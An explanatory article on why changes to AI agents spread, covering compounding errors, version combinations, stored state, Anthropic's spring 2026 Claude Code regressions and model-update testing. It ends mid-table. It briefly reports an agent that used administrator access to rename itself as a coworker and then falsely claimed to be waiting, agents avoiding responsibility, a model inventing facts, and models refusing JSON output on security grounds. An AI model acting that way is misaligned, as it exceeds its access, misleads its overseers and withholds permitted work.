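# Managing changes to AI agents: why the effects spread, and how they are tested and governed

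## What an AI agent is made of, and why a change in one part affects the rest

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until the task ends. Companies use agents to write and repair code, answer customers and operate other software. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, its written instructions, the software around it, the tools it can call and whatever it has saved from earlier work. Different organisations often control these parts and change them at different times.

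Change management is the process an organisation uses to propose, assess, test, approve and release a change, monitor the result, and reverse the change if necessary. Engineers developed it for conventional software and computer infrastructure. It is harder with agents because a small change to one part can alter how the whole system behaves, sometimes many steps later and in a part that nobody touched. Changes can also overlap, as three did in spring 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

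### The parts of an agent

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find and book a flight from Lisbon to Berlin on 12 May for under 200 euros. The request goes first to the harness (some engineers say scaffold), the software around the model, which assembles the model's input. The harness starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent's builder wrote, such as "confirm the price before paying". It then adds tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and argument format. It may also add notes from earlier sessions, such as the traveller's preference for aisle seats. The request itself comes last.

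The model receives all this as text and can only return text, so to search for flights it writes a structured request to call a tool, such as "search_flights", with the cities and the date filled in. The harness passes that request to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. The server runs the handler, the code that carries out the call, and the handler queries the airline's reservation system. The results come back as text, the harness adds them to the input, and the model runs again. After a few more rounds, the model calls a booking tool, a handler charges a card, and the airline issues a ticket. The full record of steps, calls and results is called the trajectory.

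Many harnesses and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, compare it to the bus that connects a computer to its peripherals. The harness requests a list of a server's tools, the server returns their definitions, and the harness later sends calls in a standard format. A builder can therefore add a tool without writing special code for it. However, the definitions arrive while the agent is in use, from a program that someone else may operate. These definitions, but not the handler's code, become part of the model's input.

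| Part | Role in the booking | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses each action and writes the replies | The model provider |
| System prompt | Sets standing rules, such as confirming the price | The agent's builder |
| Harness | Builds the input, passes on tool calls, manages memory | The builder, or a vendor whose product the builder uses |
| Tool definitions and handlers | Describe the search and booking tools and carry them out | The operator of the tool server |
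| Outside system | Holds the seats, takes payment, issues the ticket | The airline |
| Stored state | Keeps preferences, files and earlier messages | The agent writes it; the user or builder may edit it |

This division makes faults hard to locate. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. They observe that when such an agent misbehaves, there may be no single faulty line of code to fix, because the cause can lie in the model, the harness, a tool's interface or how these interact.

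### What ordinary change management assumes

In a conventional system, an engineer might propose changing how the booking service stores fares. A colleague would work out which other services read those fares. Automatic tests would compare the new version with the old, and the owner of the service would approve the change. The team would then begin a gradual rollout, releasing the change to a small share of users and then to more if nothing went wrong. If errors rose, the team would perform a rollback, returning the service to its earlier version.

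Managing changes to an AI agent requires four conditions. The organisation must know which parts the system has. Repeating a test on the same version must give the same result. Each part needs a named owner who can approve or refuse a change. Restoring the old version must also bring back the old behaviour.

All four are harder to rely on with an agent. The travel company's list of parts goes out of date when a tool server sends a new definition. Test results vary from run to run. One of Lyu's interviewees reported different scores from the same model, scaffold and version, and asked how anyone could tell bad luck from a design flaw. The company does not control its model provider's release schedule. Rolling back to last week's system prompt does not refund a ticket that the agent bought under this week's prompt, or delete any notes it saved in between.

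### The origin in machine learning

The worry that machine learning makes the parts of a system hard to separate is older than agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described maintenance problems from their experience at Google. When a model makes predictions from many inputs, or features, a change in the values of one feature may change the weight the model gives to all the others. They called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and said it also applies to learning settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) give the example of an engineer changing the default value of one feature from 0 to -1, which can drastically shift the behaviour of the entire system.

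Improving one part of a system can make another part perform worse. Sculley and colleagues describe an input signal with a systematic error. A model that uses the signal will probably have adapted to the error during training, so its predictions get worse when another team quietly corrects the signal. Their remedy was to keep a frozen copy of the signal until someone had vetted the new one, which engineers call version pinning. However, the frozen copy goes stale, and somebody has to maintain several versions at once.

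The principle applies to agents only by analogy. In Sculley's systems, the entanglement came largely from training, which fitted the model to all its inputs together. When a tool server rewords a description, nobody retrains the language model, but the new wording enters its input and can change the agent's next action. Evidence that effects spread in agents therefore has to come from language models. Effects could spread by three routes: along a sequence of steps, across combinations of versions, and through stored state.

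### Along a sequence of steps

The simplest model of a long task assumes that it has n steps, that each step succeeds independently with probability p, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then p^n. For a task of 50 steps, a change that lowers p from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the chance of success from about 61% to about 36%. A test of 100 separate steps would show, on average, one failure before the change and two after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

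Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length of task at which success drops to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds (s = 0.5), this comes to about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 34 steps at p = 0.98, so doubling the error rate roughly halves the length of task that the agent can manage. They stress that, conversely, a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks.

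They also make clear that the formula rests on assumptions that real models violate. One is that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it noticed and fully repaired half of its errors, a step that fails 2% of the time would do lasting harm only 1% of the time, and the success rate on the 50-step task would return to 61%. It is uncertain how often agents manage this. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample excludes every run that recovered, so these figures don't estimate how often recovery works. They do show that the information needed for a repair is often available but unused.

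The formula also treats errors as independent, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9% on reasoning steps that followed an error, against 3.1% on steps that followed a correct one. If errors cluster in this way, the same number of errors falls on fewer runs, so the chance of a run with no errors is higher than p^n suggests.

Accuracy may also decline as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested this way, was almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of its runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have had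 no mistakes after 15 turns.

### The evidence from repeated document editing

Editing one document many times is a useful test case because each edit starts from the result of the last. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built a benchmark at Microsoft Research from 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task has an inverse. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. Each round trip takes two interactions, so ten round trips take 20. A perfect model would end with the original document, so the researchers needed no reference answers. For each domain, they wrote a program that parses the document and scores how much of its content survived.

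They ran 19 models from six developers. By the end, the average model had lost half of the content. The three best lost about a quarter, with final scores of 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 71.5% for GPT 5.4. Results varied widely by domain. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models kept the files essentially intact, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached the researchers' 98% threshold in only 11 of the 52 domains.

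About 80% of the loss came from occasional failures in which a single round trip lost ten points or more, and these failures allow a fairly direct check of p^n. Claude 4.6 Opus completed the first round trip without such a failure in 86.3% of runs. At that rate, ten independent round trips would leave about 23% of runs without a large failure, but the actual figure was 50.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the formula gives 51%, and the actual figure was 61.9%. Large failures therefore accumulate over successive round trips, but more slowly than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that some documents are much easier than others, and the runs that still have no large failure after several round trips are mostly those with easy documents.

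Two comparisons in the study matter more than the averages to anyone who has to approve a change. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. A team that tested them on only one round trip, or two interactions, would have concluded that the models were interchangeable. The researchers also included irrelevant documents in the model's input by default, and removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. A builder who changed the harness so that it retrieved more loosely related files would see almost no effect in a short test.

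It is less clear how far this applies to commercial agents. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and rewrote the documents themselves. When the researchers gave four GPT models a basic harness that could read files, write files and run code, their final scores were six points lower on average than without tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and notes that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That seems fair. Although the study is good evidence that errors accumulate when nothing intervenes, it is weak evidence of how fast they accumulate in any particular product.

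Developers have also replaced several of the models. Snorkel AI's leaderboard of coding agents lists GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, which succeed GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The newer models would probably score higher on document editing, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o in November 2024 to 71.5% with GPT 5.4 in March 2026. They still do poorly on long tasks elsewhere. On Snorkel's benchmark, which follows a program through successive checkpoints, the four top-ranked runs solved only 14 to 16% of checkpoints by the "strict" measure.

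### Across combinations of versions

The number of possible configurations also multiplies with each part that can change. If the model, system prompt, harness, tool definitions and handlers each exist in three versions (such as previous, current and candidate), there are 3^5 = 243 configurations. Testing all of them on 100 tasks, with ten runs per task because results vary, takes 243,000 runs. One of Lyu's interviewees said it was prohibitively expensive to run a full regression test, which checks that nothing that used to work has broken, even once for every code change.

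Few teams need to test all 243 configurations. If faults arise only between two parts at a time, there are ten pairs to consider, each with nine combinations of versions. That makes 90 cases, and each configuration a team tests covers ten of them. But a test plan built around pairs can miss a fault that appears only when three particular versions are combined.

Lyu and colleagues describe how two parts of an agent can work well separately but badly together. Builders add rules and fallbacks to a harness to make up for the current model's weaknesses. When they switch to a stronger model, the same rules hold it back; one interviewee called them shackles. Good results in the provider's tests and months of reliable use of the harness would not reveal this problem. If the team pinned every version, it would have only one configuration to maintain, but it can pin only the parts it controls.

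### Through stored state

An agent's early output often becomes its later input. In the travel example, the agent might misread one request and save a note that the traveller wants only morning flights, which then shapes every later booking. If a flawed system prompt caused the misreading, the note will remain after the prompt is fixed.

Sinha and colleagues isolated one form of this effect by replacing a model's earlier answers in the running-total task with a history whose error rate they controlled. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn was somewhat lower even after an error-free history, so the length of the input does some harm by itself, but the errors did more. Larger models were also affected. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected, which suggests that builders can avoid this effect by choosing such a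 model. That choice does not solve the problem of a false note, because the note looks like any other fact.

State outside the agent is even harder to repair. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. They judge that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

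### Comparison with ordinary distributed software

An engineer may object that none of this is unique to agents. An online shop also depends on services that other companies own and change. The chance of failure grows in the same way as a chain of services gets longer, the possible combinations of versions multiply in the same way, and a wrong value in a database spreads to everything that reads it. The results can be just as bad. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code ran unexpectedly.

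The objection's arithmetic is right, but conventional software has firmer boundaries between its parts than an agent does. Lin and colleagues write that each layer depends only on the interface of the layer below, not on how that layer works inside, which is why programs written for Intel processors four decades ago still run. When someone changes an interface, a compiler or a format check will often find the callers that no longer match it.

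A program can check only part of the link between a model and a tool. It can verify that a date has the right format, but the tool's description is prose, and the model's choice of action depends on the wording. If the operator changes "books a flight" to "books the best available flight", every format check still passes, but the model may stop comparing fares before it calls the tool. Nobody can list in advance the rewordings that matter. A document's file format can also matter. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) traces errors in language-model workflows to the way different formats alter the text that reaches the model. Converting documents to a more stable format beforehand removed a substantial part of these errors.

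Failures can also be harder to notice. According to *Agent Mesh* (2026), when one agent hands work to another, the usual failure is a series of successful actions that no longer advance the task. In one case an agent made 54 successful calls in a loop before a human noticed. A monitor that counts error messages would not have detected this. Retries are another difficulty. A conventional payment service attaches a key to each request so that a repeated request does not charge the customer twice. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request afresh, possibly in different words, so a key derived from the first version may not match the second. If the keys differ, the traveller could end up with two tickets.

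Still, the difference is one of degree. Programmers also rely on behaviour that an interface doesn't guarantee, and the builders of agents can move the riskiest decisions from written instructions into code. For example, a handler that rejects any fare above 200 euros will do so however the model interprets its instructions. Lyu and colleagues recommend such controls, including narrow permissions and explicit human approval for dangerous actions, and about 81% of their survey respondents rated the practice effective.

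## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes that overlapped

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had become careless, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes. Anthropic changed a setting that the harness sends with each request, then the way the harness handled old reasoning, then the wording of the system prompt, but did not alter the model. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. The problem also affected Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

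| Change | Live in 2026 | Purpose | What went wrong | Models | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, lower usage | Users found the agent less intelligent | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic restored the higher default |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to an old session | The harness repeated the deletion on every turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic fixed the bug |
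| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Anthropic removed the instruction |

Only the first two changes were live at the same time, from 26 March to 7 April. The third change, the length limits, came six days after Anthropic fixed the idle-session bug. But complaints about the three changes blended together, and a single investigation ran from early March until after the third change.

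### A lower default for reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or calls a tool. More reasoning generally improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure usage. Claude Code lets users choose an effort level. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

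On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A dialog in the program explained the reasons for the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded with notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team discussed the change on Hacker News, one programmer replied that he had learned of the new default only when the quality of the output collapsed, and that the repairs took him perhaps a day.

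This change contained no bug, and Anthropic's tests had correctly predicted a small loss. But a small average loss can include a large loss for some users. Suppose that 90 of 100 test tasks are easy and unaffected, while success on the ten hard ones drops from 80% to 50%. The overall score falls by three points, though a programmer who gives the agent only hard tasks sees a drop of 30 points.

Anthropic now calls the change the wrong trade-off and dates the reversal to 7 April. But the entry for that date in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code, records a return to high effort only for customers who use an API key or a cloud provider, and for those on Team and Enterprise plans. Neither that entry nor any later one up to 18 April mentions individual subscribers. Either Anthropic changed the default for individual subscribers without a release note, or they stayed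 on medium effort for longer than the April account implies.

### Reasoning cleared from idle sessions

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so the reasons for its previous edits are available to it on each turn.

Prompt caching keeps this repetition affordable. The provider stores the input in processed form, and when the next request begins with the same text, it processes only what is new. After a period without activity, the provider discards the stored version. The first message after a long break is therefore slow and expensive, because the provider has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Cherny's extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, in which that one message would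 use a significant part of the user's allowance.

Anthropic wanted to make that message cheaper. The change it released on 26 March was meant to make the harness drop old reasoning from the first request after an hour's break, when the cache could not be used anyway, and then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

Because of a bug, the harness never switched the deletion off. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request instructed the API to delete all the reasoning except the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the message started a new turn, and the agent lost even the reasoning behind what it was doing.

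Suppose the agent had read two files and concluded that it must not rename a function in the first because the second depended on it. A few turns later, its input would still contain both files and its edits, but not that conclusion. It might work out the dependency again or rename the function. The remaining text still looked like a normal conversation, so the model carried on from it. To users, the results looked like forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

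The bug probably also explains a seemingly unrelated complaint that usage limits were running out too quickly. The provider can reuse a cached conversation only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one. After each deletion, it had to process everything beyond that point again. A feature intended to reduce processing for one request after a break therefore increased it for every request that followed. Anthropic says it believes the bug and the complaint are linked, but gives no measurements.

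Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101. The release notes for that version list dozens of other fixes but not this one, so a user who had struggled with a forgetful agent could not have learned the cause from the notes.

### Length limits in the system prompt

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write at length. Anthropic says this helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. In the weeks before the release, engineers adapted the harness to the new model. Their changes included a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. They tested the instruction for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and released it with the model. They had written it for Opus 4.7, but it also went to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

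While investigating the complaints, the engineers tested the prompt by ablation. They removed one line, ran the evaluations again and compared the scores with those for the full prompt. This time they used a broader set of evaluations, and on one of them the length limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic does not explain why shorter messages would produce worse code. Perhaps the text between tool calls serves as a running plan that the model rereads on later turns.

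Anthropic also says that the limits caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. Ablation can find this kind of fault because it tests each line with all the others present. It cannot find a fault that two lines each cause independently, because removing one leaves the other in place. Engineers would have to remove lines in pairs to find that fault, and a 50-line prompt has 1,225 pairs. They would also have to repeat the work for each model.

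The 3% figure is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or say how much the score varies between identical runs, and it takes many runs to distinguish such a small fall from chance. A team that checks many lines against many evaluations will also see some scores fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because scores on the same evaluation fell for two models. Anthropic was right to delete the line before it had better evidence, because doing so had almost no downside.

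### Why the faults took weeks to find

The complaints varied because the three changes affected different users at different times. In late March, a programmer who worked in short sessions was affected only by the lower default effort level, while one who came back to a session after lunch was also affected by the deletion bug. A third who had set the effort level to high by hand might have noticed nothing until the length limits arrived. Anthropic saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first found it hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. Complaints of this kind are common in the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that OpenAI denied having made significant changes.

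The deletion bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's own staff, some of whom ran a build for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder for engineers to reproduce. One affected how internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

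Catching this bug also requires an unusually specific test, which must leave a session idle for an hour, or simulate the wait, and then continue for at least two turns. The designers intended old reasoning to be deleted on the first turn after the break, and the deletion becomes a fault only on the second. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. However, in a note with the same title as Anthropic's account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counts 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimates that he spends more time prompting in them than in new ones. His habits may be unusual, but Anthropic could have used its own records of how often people return to old sessions to decide what to test.

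After finding the cause, Anthropic ran its automated Code Review tool on the changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the other relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The extra code matters because the bug arose from the interaction of the harness's memory management, the API and the reasoning feature, and a reviewer who saw only one of them could have judged it correct. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one bug, and the testers already knew which changes contained it. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code. Opus 4.7 also did not become generally available until three weeks after the bug was released.

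Anthropic was also slow to explain the problem publicly. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first attributed the complaints to deliberate changes to waiting times and token use, which they said the public changelog had announced. The 26 March release notes mention a new prompt encouraging people who have been away for 75 minutes to clear the session, but not the deletion of reasoning. The 16 April notes do not mention the length limits.

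Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The suspicion was reasonable, because all three changes were supposed to reduce the amount of text that the models process or produce. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it attributed the faults to specific technical causes and maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models. Its stated aims of shortening waits and making usage allowances last longer would also explain the changes, and the deletion bug increased the load on its servers.

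### Stella Laurenzo's analysis of session logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In a GitHub complaint quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that "Claude has regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering." She dated the decline to February and wrote that her team had searched months of logs for the reason. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she added that every senior engineer on the team had reported similar experiences.

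The programmer Ben Vanik posted a full report with the same counts under his GitHub name. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Vanik explains that Claude wrote the report from his own data, so the numbers seem to describe one person's work on four projects, though other members of the team may have had the same experience.

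The report's main measure is the agent's ratio of file reads to file edits, which fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. An agent that edits code it has not read is more likely to break something. Vanik's interruptions of the agent also rose, from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls. These measures are useful because they count what the agent did and do not depend on anyone's impression of its quality.

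InfoQ judges that the reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates only partly support this. The logs cover four weeks of the lower effort default, one week of the deletion bug and none of the length limits. The weekly ratio had already fallen from 6.3 at the start of February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change on Anthropic's list, the lower default of 4 March. It kept falling after that change, to 1.7 in the week of 16 March, which is consistent with the lower default. The April account does not explain the earlier decline, which was larger.

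The report attributes the problems to shorter reasoning. In early March, Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users, and the local logs no longer contained the text. Cherny replied that this affected only the display, and that a model analysing such logs might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The report partly answers this objection by using the signature attached to each block of reasoning, a string of characters that remains in the log. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.971). From the signatures, the report estimates that median reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month, and was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March. The large fall therefore came before the default was lowered, and if the relation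 between the two lengths still held after the text disappeared, the lower default made little difference to how long the model typically reasoned for this user.

Cherny named a possible cause of the earlier fall, which was Claude Code's switch to adaptive thinking on 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6. Adaptive thinking lets the model decide how long to reason. In a separate exchange in April, Cherny examined five transcripts from a dissatisfied user and found that every request had asked for high effort, yet the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off. One user who did so reported a huge improvement, but another soon had similar poor results. Anthropic's April account doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so its list of three causes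 may be incomplete. If it is, part of what users noticed came with the new model, and a change of model is harder to undo than a change to a line in a prompt.

Logs of ordinary work cannot settle the matter, because the work changed too. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects, and different projects may require different amounts of reading. The report also records 173 occasions after 8 March on which a script caught the agent trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and none before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such incidents, so there may be no earlier catches only because the script did not yet exist.

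Some of the report's totals also look unreliable. It lists 1,498 API requests in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes much of the increase to wasted effort. But its percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first two weeks alone, which would mean about ten calls per request, so the February count is probably incomplete. Showing what caused the decline would require running the same tasks with each change switched on and off. Anthropic did this for the lines of the prompt, but a customer cannot do it for settings on the provider's servers.

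Other outside figures are less useful as evidence. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and task completion. She does not report how the team combined these into one figure, or which weeks it compared. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These tests compare different models rather than different weeks, and the differences are too small to support a sudden decline.

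### The promised remedies

Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation and promised several changes to its own process.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public build | Deletion bug | The display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even in public builds |
| Code Review sees more repositories | Deletion bug | The evidence is one bug that engineers already knew about |
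| Broad evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, continued ablation, and tools for auditing prompts | Length limits | Engineers can find only what the evaluations measure |
| Changes written for one model go only to that model | Length limits on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 would still have received them |
| Waiting periods, more evaluations and gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence | Lower default effort | Someone must first recognise that a change belongs in this group |
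| Explanations of product decisions on X and GitHub | Confusion about the lower default | Users learn of a change, but the explanation does not detect a fault |

Gradual rollout would have been most useful for the effort setting. Anthropic could have compared people on medium with people still on high during the same weeks, to separate the effect of the change from the usual level of complaints. A waiting period, which Anthropic calls a soak period, lets a change run before wider release so that slow problems can appear. This alone would probably not have stopped the length limits, which had already been tested for several weeks with evaluations that did not detect the fall.

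This rule might not have covered the deletion bug. Anthropic had planned the change as an efficiency improvement, and the new controls would have applied only if somebody had asked whether an agent works less well without its old reasoning. Gradual rollout could also make the next fault harder to trace, unless Anthropic records which changes each user has received and compares complaints on that basis. It puts more versions into use at the same time, and the faults took so long to find partly because different users had different versions of the problem.

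There is little public evidence on whether the remedies worked, and the April account gives no target for outsiders to judge them against. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in the system prompt after the announced reversal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and said that the output improved, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. That conclusion is too strong, because the same person wrote the script and judged the results. The user also quotes the phrase "short and concise", which differs from the wording of the limits Anthropic said it had removed, so the user and Anthropic may both be right. Comparing the full system prompts sent before and after 20 April would show whether the numerical limits had been removed.

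## When the model provider changes the model under an unchanged agent

In the Claude Code case, Anthropic changed the harness but not the model. A model provider can also change the model while a company keeps its prompts, harness and tools the same. The provider may point an existing model name to a newer version, alter the servers that run the model, or withdraw the model so that the company has to choose another.

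*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2023 study of ChatGPT in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Working code would also fail this test if the model put explanatory text around it, so the fall does not prove that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The paper's own experiment compares more recent models.

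### The same prompts on seven Claude models

Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts that ask for code. Some ask for login and session functions, some for checks on user input, and some for structured output such as JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. Each prompt included explicit requirements, such as that the code pass tests, that the output follow a strict format, or that the reply contain only code. The researchers entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, three to five times each, for seven models ranging from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6.

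Login functions and database code remained stable across the models, but structured output varied. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of exception (the signal code raises when something goes wrong). Programs usually catch exceptions by type, so a new type can crash the calling program even if the function still rejects the same bad input.

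Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on the application. When a prompt left out some data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty, citing security concerns. The provider cannot test for both behaviours, because a program that drafts text for a person to check might need the JSON produced anyway, while one that sends invoices might need it returned empty.

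One result is weak evidence of a silent change. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and the researchers take this as a sign that Anthropic had changed something in its infrastructure. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. If a prompt yields correct code 90% of the time and gets three runs a day, it will pass all three on the first day and fail at least one on the second about 20% of the time, even if nothing has changed.

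The researchers describe the work as exploratory. They give no pass rates, so readers cannot tell how much less stable structured output was. The web interface does not show exact version numbers, and it is itself a harness that Anthropic can change. Some comparisons are between a small model and a large one, a bigger difference than most updates involve. The researchers also used prompts for single pieces of code, not for long tasks with tools. The study is reasonable evidence that output formats are a weak point when models change, but it does not measure how often they break.

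### Contracts, risk groups and a gate

Chishti and colleagues propose that the company using a model write down its requirements for the model in a "production contract". Their example is an assistant that writes backend code. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its JSON must be valid, and none of its code may violate the security rules. The company groups its tests by these risks and scores each group separately, so that better database code cannot make up for broken JSON. Before each update, a gate compares every score with its threshold. If any score falls short, the team holds the update back while it adapts the prompt, revises the workflow or falls back on another model, and then tests again. *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes suspending an agent after every model release until it passes validation again.

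The researchers admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A threshold of 100% is easy to write into a contract but hard to check. After five clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, and showing that failures are rarer than 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Statistical methods such as AgentAssay aim to reduce the amount of testing needed.

To serve as a gate, the tests also have to run before the change takes effect. If the provider changes a model without changing its name, users get the new behaviour before anyone runs the tests, which can then only detect problems after the fact. The proposal therefore works best where the provider lets customers stay on the old version while they test the new one.

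### Negative flips

Separate scores for each group are still averages, and an average can rise even as the model starts getting some individual cases wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. In a math problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated $7,425 for the week. Qwen3, which scores higher on average, answered $2,925, which counts only one weekday.

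A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. The term came into language processing from image recognition in 2021. Suppose that an old model gets 80 of 100 test cases right and a new one gets 85. The improvement of five could arise like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 preserved | 10 broken | 80 |
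| Old model wrong | 15 fixed | 5 still wrong | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

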